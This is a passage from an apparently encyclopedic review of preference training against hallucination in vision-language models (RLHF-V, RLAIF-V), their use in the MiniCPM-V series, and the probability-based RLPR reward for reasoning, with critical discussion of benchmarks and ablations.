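Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that when people or other models wrote the preferred answer and LLaVA 1.5 wrote the rejected one, the model can tell them apart by superficial patterns of style and learn those instead of accuracy. The second is that the RLHF-V data corrects other models' mistakes. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers in the released dataset, the original LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote none. The group compared the models' scores across the eight question types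 in MMHal-Bench and found almost no correlation between LLaVA 1.5 and either Muffin (−0.09) or the original LLaVA (−0.08). This is weak evidence for the second explanation because each type has only about twelve questions.

Better evidence on what the two datasets teach comes from *Painting with Words* (2025), a paper from outside the group. Ye, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on several preference datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all of them. The model trained on RLHF-V's corrections picked the preferred answer in 94.7% of RLHF-V pairs but only 48.7% of RLAIF-V pairs, which is no better than guessing. The model trained on RLAIF-V data scored 68.1% on RLAIF-V pairs and 49.5% on RLHF-V pairs. If both had learned mainly to recognize accurate answers, each should have done better than chance on the other's data. The 94.7% score also suggests that corrected answers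 have an easily recognizable feature, although the RLHF-V paper said that corrections exclude shallow bias.

This weakens the earlier case for human corrections, but it does not show that AI judges are better than human ones. The table has no row in which people corrected LLaVA 1.5's own answers, which is how RLHF-V was supposed to work and close to how it did work for Muffin. The experiment shows that corrections lose much of their value when a different model trains on them. Each new model would therefore need its own corrections, which still favors the cheaper method. Adding the human data to RLAIF-V's feedback did reduce hallucination further.

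### Should a model train on its own answers?

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can hardly learn an answer that the reference model would almost never give. The gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)))$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the answers' scores grows. If the model initially gives a corrected passage a probability of one in a trillion, and training makes it a million times more likely, its probability is still only one in a million. But with $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the worse answer's probability, this factor has already dropped to 0.2. Yang and colleagues tested 200 heavily revised answers and found that ordinary DPO barely changed their probability.

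Their own method, OPA-DPO, combines corrections with the model's own answers. GPT-4V corrects the model's answers with as few changes as possible. The model first trains to imitate the corrected versions, which makes them likely, and only then goes through a modified form of DPO. They tested it on LLaVA 1.5 7B, along with the published RLAIF-V model:

| Version of LLaVA 1.5 7B | Object HalBench, response-level | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, share of real objects mentioned |
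|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Imitation only | 28.0 | 23.2 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 23.0 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 13.0 | 11.6 | 47.9 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 16.0 | 16.2 | 50.4 |

Adding the imitation step nearly halved the rates that DPO reached alone, which supports the argument. OPA-DPO also beat RLAIF-V on both hallucination measures, using 4,800 examples instead of 16,000. But OPA-DPO depends on GPT-4V, takes some of its reference answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, and mentions fewer real objects. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, hallucinating in 38% of answers compared with 45% for OPA-DPO. RLAIF-V's Object HalBench rate was 16.0% in this retest, higher than the 10.5% its developers reported but still far below the base model's.

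Ye and colleagues found a case where answers from other models helped. Their method, FeedQuill, trains reward models on the preference data and then uses reinforcement learning. With LLaVA 1.5 13B, preference data from other models gave a higher score for detailed descriptions than the model's own data (34.8 against 26.3) but lower scores on two other tests. Using both was best. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and uses the other models' answers only to train the reward model. Even with DPO, the answers don't have to come from the model being trained, since pairs that OmniLMM generated and judged also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5.

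Training a model on its own answers is not enough without good labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) ran one round of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model's own answers. The model's share of hallucinated objects fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with verified pairs, 7.9% with pairs chosen by a reward model, and 8.2% with random pairs. The paper calls the effect independent of the labels, but random pairs lowered the share by only 0.1 percentage points.

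The main weakness of using only a model's own answers is that both answers in a pair may contain the same error. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Yu co-authored, describes a method that addresses this. If an answer claims that Big Ben shows 3:30, the method asks the model several times what time Big Ben shows. A labeler model scores the replies, and the model then rewrites the answer twice, using high-scoring replies for the preferred version and low-scoring ones for the rejected version. To correct a claim, the method needs only one good reply in several tries, whereas ordinary sampling needs a single answer that gets everything right.

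Other researchers have replaced the compute-heavy judge. In *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) deliberately produce the worse answer by having the model partly ignore the image, then use the much smaller CLIP to catch pairs that are the wrong way round. This cut LLaVA 1.5 13B's Object HalBench rate from 51.6% to 9.4%. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the preferred answers come from RLAIF-V's data, but the rejected ones are continuations of preferred answers cut off halfway. This gave a rate of 7.6%. The setups differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that claim-by-claim judging is not the only way to get very low rates on this benchmark.

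### Does counting errors reward saying less?

RLAIF-V's score counts errors and gives no credit for correct claims. An answer with five claims and one error scores better than an answer with twenty claims and two errors, even though the second has a lower error rate and is much more informative. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the percentage of rejected claims. People agreed with fewer of the resulting pairs (83.3%), and the trained model hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 13.3% with the count. But Object HalBench doesn't penalize omissions either, so these results can't show whether using the count makes the model leave out useful information.

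Hansang Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this loss of coverage on 500 COCO photographs. The published RLAIF-V 7B model named 2.2 kinds of objects per description, compared with 3.2 for LLaVA 1.5 7B, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. Yet its descriptions were slightly longer, at 93 words compared with 90. A length filter cannot prevent this, because it controls the number of words, not the number of objects described. When Lee made the model write longer descriptions, it recovered only 2% of the lost coverage, because it mostly repeated objects it had already named.

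Lee then tested how much of the improvement the base model could match by ending its answers earlier. He raised the probability of the token that ends an answer until LLaVA 1.5 mentioned as few real objects as RLAIF-V. This lowered its mention-level hallucination rate from 14.4% to about 7.7%, compared with 3.4% for RLAIF-V. Ending answers earlier therefore reproduced 61% of the gain, and 58% on a second set of photographs. RLAIF-V's remaining advantage of four to five points was the largest among the four trained models in the study. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost little coverage, ending answers earlier reproduced only 20% of the gain.

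So RLAIF-V's descriptions include less, and a smaller share of what they include is wrong. Whether this is a net improvement depends on the measure. On Lee's combined score for accuracy and coverage, RLAIF-V's gain of 1.8 points was not statistically significant. On DeCapBench, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues that checks detailed descriptions for both errors and omissions, training on RLAIF-V data raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's score from 24.5 to 28.2, while training on three other preference datasets lowered it.

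Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found the same problem in six methods that change only how a model generates text, without retraining it. These methods also tended to make answers less informative as hallucinations fell. A direct remedy is to reward correct detail. FeedQuill checks claims much as RLAIF-V does, but adds a second reward for the number of claims. Rewarding only the share of correct claims brought LLaVA 1.5 7B's score on DeCapBench to 25.2, rewarding only the number of claims lowered it to 10.0, and using both rewards raised it to 34.5.

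### "Super GPT-4V trustworthiness"

The paper's title claims "super GPT-4V trustworthiness" from open-source AI feedback. For the 12B model, the claim holds on Object HalBench and on MHumanEval, where 52 of its answers contain a hallucination, compared with 67 of GPT-4V's. Without best-of-N, the model trails GPT-4V on MMHal-Bench. Its trustworthiness scores on RefoMB, 58.1% and 54.8%, are above 50%, but neither is a clear win because the margins of error are about ten points for the smaller set of instructions and six for the larger. It does much worse in text reading, with 31.8% and 32.1%.

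Trustworthiness here means only the absence of false statements. On overall quality, the 12B model won 28.3% of comparisons on the smaller set. In one example from the paper, the models were asked about the colors of a room shown before and after renovation. RLAIF-V 12B mentioned whites, beiges and some color from the artwork. GPT-4V listed the colors of the walls, floor and furniture in both pictures, including a gold mirror and a potted plant. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so even a clear win over it would be weak evidence of how RLAIF-V compares with current proprietary models.

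## Use in the MiniCPM-V models and extension to reasoning with RLPR

The group went on to use both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V to train the models it releases. The first of these models was OmniLMM-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, trained with RLHF-V. On Object HalBench, 4.5% of the objects it mentions are not in the image, compared with 7.5% for the original RLHF-V model. But OmniLMM was stronger than Muffin to begin with, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the method.

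In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues then trained two smaller models, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2, on preference pairs that OmniLMM had generated and judged. Both hallucinated less afterward. Developers of a small model can therefore reuse existing pairs instead of running a labeler model themselves, even though the pairs don't target their own model's mistakes.

### RLAIF-V in the MiniCPM-V series

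MiniCPM-V models are small enough to run on phones and laptops. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the first three in *Efficient GPT-4V level multimodal large language model for deployment on edge devices*, published in Nature Communications. Separate reports cover two later models.

| Model | Parameters | RLAIF-V training | Yu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 1.0 (2024) | 2 billion | None | Second |
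| MiniCPM-V 2.0 (2024) | 2 billion | Last phase, with OmniLMM 12B as labeler | Second |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (2024) | 8 billion | Last phase, with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as labeler | Second |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (2025) | 8 billion | After instruction tuning, on images and video | First |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (2026) | 9 billion | Last step, on images | Fourth |

The group applied RLAIF-V to the 2024 models after pre-training and instruction tuning. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and trained on 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images. If the labeler for MiniCPM-V 2.0 was the released version of OmniLMM, which had learned from RLHF-V's human corrections, then MiniCPM-V 2.0 also learned indirectly from human feedback.

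MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 hallucinated less than GPT-4V on Object HalBench. Yao and colleagues credit RLAIF-V and RLHF-V for this, although their account of the training describes only RLAIF-V. They don't compare the model before and after RLAIF-V training. In one experiment, they replaced the whole training pipeline with the simpler one used for LLaVA-1.5, which has no preference training. But this changed several things at once, and they report no Object HalBench scores for it.

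For MiniCPM-V 4.5, the group also used RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks to filter the examples of step-by-step reasoning in its fine-tuning data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, compare the finished model's hallucination rates, in percent, with those of other open models:

| Model | Object HalBench, response-level | Object HalBench, mention-level | MMHal-Bench, response-level |
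|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 12.3 | 6.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.7 | 7.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.0 | 8.9 | 38.2 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rates, but it leads InternVL3 by only about six of 300 descriptions on Object HalBench and GLM-4.1V by three or four of 96 answers on MMHal-Bench. It also reasoned step by step before answering, while the InternVL3 and Qwen models did not. Yu and colleagues attribute the low rates to RLAIF-V, but none of the ablations in their main text removes that stage, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

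MiniCPM-o 4.5 takes in video and sound while it speaks, so it can comment on a scene as it unfolds. Without step-by-step reasoning, it hallucinated on 24.3% of MMHal-Bench questions, about as often as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (23.9%) and less often than Qwen3-VL 8B (29.9%). Cui and colleagues report that RLAIF-V training on still images also reduced hallucination in live streaming, but they give no figures for this in their main text. The result would be useful because claims about live video are much harder to check than claims about a photograph.

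MiniCPM-V 4.6, released in May 2026, has 1.3 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB launches MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B Instruct* (2026). MiniCPM-V 4.7, released that October, comes in a 1-billion-parameter version and a 35-billion-parameter version that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. The larger version runs on an iPhone 17 Pro Max using 3 GB of memory, according to IT之家's *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026). This Chinese news report covers speed and benchmark scores but not feedback methods, so it doesn't establish whether the group still uses RLAIF-V.

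### Why reasoning needed a different reward

RLHF-V and RLAIF-V provide feedback on answers that no simple program can check. In 2025, Yu worked on the same problem in training models to reason. The standard method for this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

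Hand-written rules work well for checking an answer that is a number, but they recognize only some of the many correct ways to write a phrase or a sentence. General Reasoner, by Ma and colleagues, addresses this by training a second model, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge whether two answers agree. But the verifier needs its own training data and has to run alongside the model being trained.

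In *RLPR* (reinforcement learning with reference probability reward), Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that needs neither rules nor a verifier. The paper lists Yu as project lead. The group developed and tested RLPR on text-only models and left images for future work.

### How RLPR computes a reward

The model answers each question eight times. In each response, the group replaces the final answer with the reference answer but keeps the model's reasoning. It then runs this altered text through the same model and reads off the probability of each token in the reference answer. The reward is the average of these probabilities:

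$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y^*|} p_i$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, $|y^*|$ is its number of tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability of its $i$-th token given the question, the reasoning and the earlier tokens. If the reasoning leads toward the reference answer, the model gives the answer's tokens high probabilities and the reward is close to 1.

Averaging the token probabilities is less sensitive to a single unlikely token than the more obvious choice, the probability of the whole reference answer, which is their product. One such token can make the product tiny, even if the only problem is that the model would have used a synonym. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ by a factor of five. The geometric means, which correct for length, are still far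 apart at 0.18 and 0.32, while the ordinary averages are close, at 0.54 and 0.55.

However, averaging makes the reward far too high when the first token is the decisive part of the answer rather than a synonym. Reasoning that gives that token a 1% chance still receives a reward of 0.54.

Some reference answers are also easy to guess from the question alone. To correct for this, the group calculates the same average without any reasoning, calls it $r'$, and subtracts it:

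$$\hat{r} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\bigr)$$

The result measures how much the reasoning helped, apart from the effects of the question and the reference answer. The formula behind RLHF-V is likewise meant to separate what matters from what doesn't.

Finally, the group drops questions whose eight rewards barely differ. Such questions are usually too easy or too hard, so the model has little to learn from comparing its responses. The group bases the cutoff on a moving average of the spread in rewards, because that spread changes as the model improves.

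### Results

The group trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from General Reasoner's collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four general benchmarks and on the full set of seven, which adds three in mathematics.

| Method | Source of the reward | Four general benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | none | 44.9 | 40.9 |
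| VeriFree | Probability of the whole reference answer | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| General Reasoner | Verifier model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| RLVR | Rules | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | Average token probability | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR came out ahead, but it led rule-based RLVR by only one point. RLVR is the fairest comparison because it used the same kind of training data. RLPR's largest lead over it was 3.2 points on TheoremQA, a set of about 750 science questions. A single test of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, RLPR was 1.4 points behind. With other starting models, RLPR led RLVR by an average of 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 points for Gemma 2 2B.

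The lead over VeriFree is larger but less certain. Zhou and colleagues had published VeriFree results only for a newer family of Qwen models, so Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 version themselves. They tried VeriFree's original prompt and their own, and reported the better result. In a separate test with a smaller model, VeriFree's performance fell by 8 points with one of three prompt formats, while RLPR's stayed about the same.

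### What each part of RLPR contributed

The group removed one part at a time and tested the results on TheoremQA and Minerva, a benchmark of mathematical and scientific problems:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtracting $r'$ | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without dropping questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Whole-answer probability instead of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |
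| Rule-based RLVR | 52.2 | 54.9 |

Of RLPR's three parts, averaging the token probabilities matters most. When the reward was instead the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, training made the model worse. VeriFree also uses that kind of reward, but only for reference answers of up to about seven tokens, where the product is less likely to shrink to near zero. RLPR needs both of its other parts to outperform rule-based rewards, since removing either one leaves it about level with RLVR.

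It is less clear why subtracting $r'$ helps. In GRPO, the training algorithm that the paper appears to use, a response's reward counts only relative to the average reward for the same question. Since $r'$ is the same for all eight responses, it should cancel out. The subtraction matters only when the reasoning makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning, because the formula then sets the reward to zero. If this happens in all eight responses, their rewards are equal and the question is dropped. So the gain may come from discarding cases where the reasoning did not help, rather than from removing bias in general.

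### How good is the reward?

Yu and colleagues also tested how well the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. They took 50 questions from each of two datasets, one general and one mathematical, and had people mark eight responses to each question as correct or wrong. They measured how often a correct response got a higher reward than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

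Rules scored 0.95 on mathematical questions but only 0.61 on general ones, while General Reasoner's verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. The probability reward beat the verifier by at least 2% on mathematical questions and 20% on general ones, even when a model with 0.5 billion parameters produced it.

The rules' main error was rejecting correct answers. If they never accepted a wrong one, a score of 0.61 would mean they recognized only about 22% of the correct ones. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the group kept only questions with both correct and wrong responses. Even so, training with such a poor reward ended only one point behind RLPR. A model can evidently learn a lot from a reward that misses many correct answers, as long as it rarely rewards wrong ones.

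On mathematical questions, where rules already work well, the probability reward adds less. When the group combined rule-based and probability rewards, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva. They argue that a finer reward helps because, if the correct answer is 200, 199 is better than 1. That may be true of a rough estimate, but in most mathematical problems both answers are wrong.

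The group also checked whether the reward was biased toward long responses and found no sign of it. The average correlation between reward and length was −0.06.

### Limits and later methods

RLPR replaces the verifier but still needs a correct reference answer for every training question. This is a problem for open-ended tasks such as describing a photograph, where there is no single correct text. RLPR therefore does not replace RLAIF-V, which needs no reference answers.

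Another weakness is that the reward ignores the answer the model gave. If the reasoning makes the reference answer likely but the model then writes a wrong one, the whole response still gets a high reward, including the wrong answer. This should be uncommon, because reasoning that favors the reference answer will usually lead the model to write it.

Later work questions RLPR's use of average probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards based on the probability of the reference answer and found that only the logarithm of that probability worked well both in mathematics and on long answers that no program can check. Methods that use the probability itself, such as VeriFree, stopped improving on long answers because the probability of producing the exact reference text was almost zero. This criticism does not necessarily apply to RLPR, whose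 average does not shrink as the answer gets longer.

Still, the logarithm of the whole answer's probability is a serious alternative, because it also avoids vanishing rewards but doesn't obscure the effect of unlikely tokens. In the three-token example, the logarithms of the two probabilities are −5.1 and −3.5, so the difference that RLPR almost removes remains large. The main ablation in the RLPR paper compares the average with the probability of the whole answer but not with its logarithm. *GeneralThinker* (2026), a close successor to RLPR, also uses the logarithm. Like RLPR, it replaces the model's final answer with the reference answer and keeps the reasoning.

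### RLPR in the MiniCPM models

The group applied RLPR to images in MiniCPM-V 4.5. It scored answers of only a few tokens with rules, which gave the right reward 98% of the time. For longer answers, or those with units, it used RLPR's probability reward. The total reward also included terms for format, repetition and human preference. The preference term came from a separate reward model that scored only the final answer.

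The group did isolate the effect here by training one version with rules alone and another with rules and the probability reward, then comparing them on OpenCompass, a collection of eight general benchmarks. The combined version scored higher throughout, and Yu and colleagues say the benefit became especially clear as training continued. They explain that rules can handle only a small, simple part of the training data. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning from more questions rather than from better rewards on the same ones.

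For MiniCPM-o 4.5, Cui and colleagues instead combine rules with CompassVerifier, a separate judge model that catches correct answers the rules miss. They do not mention RLPR in this role in the main text. They call the judge efficient but do not compare it with RLPR's probability reward. For reasoning, at least, the newer model went back to the kind of external verifier that RLPR was meant to make unnecessary, but it still used RLAIF-V as the final step against hallucination.
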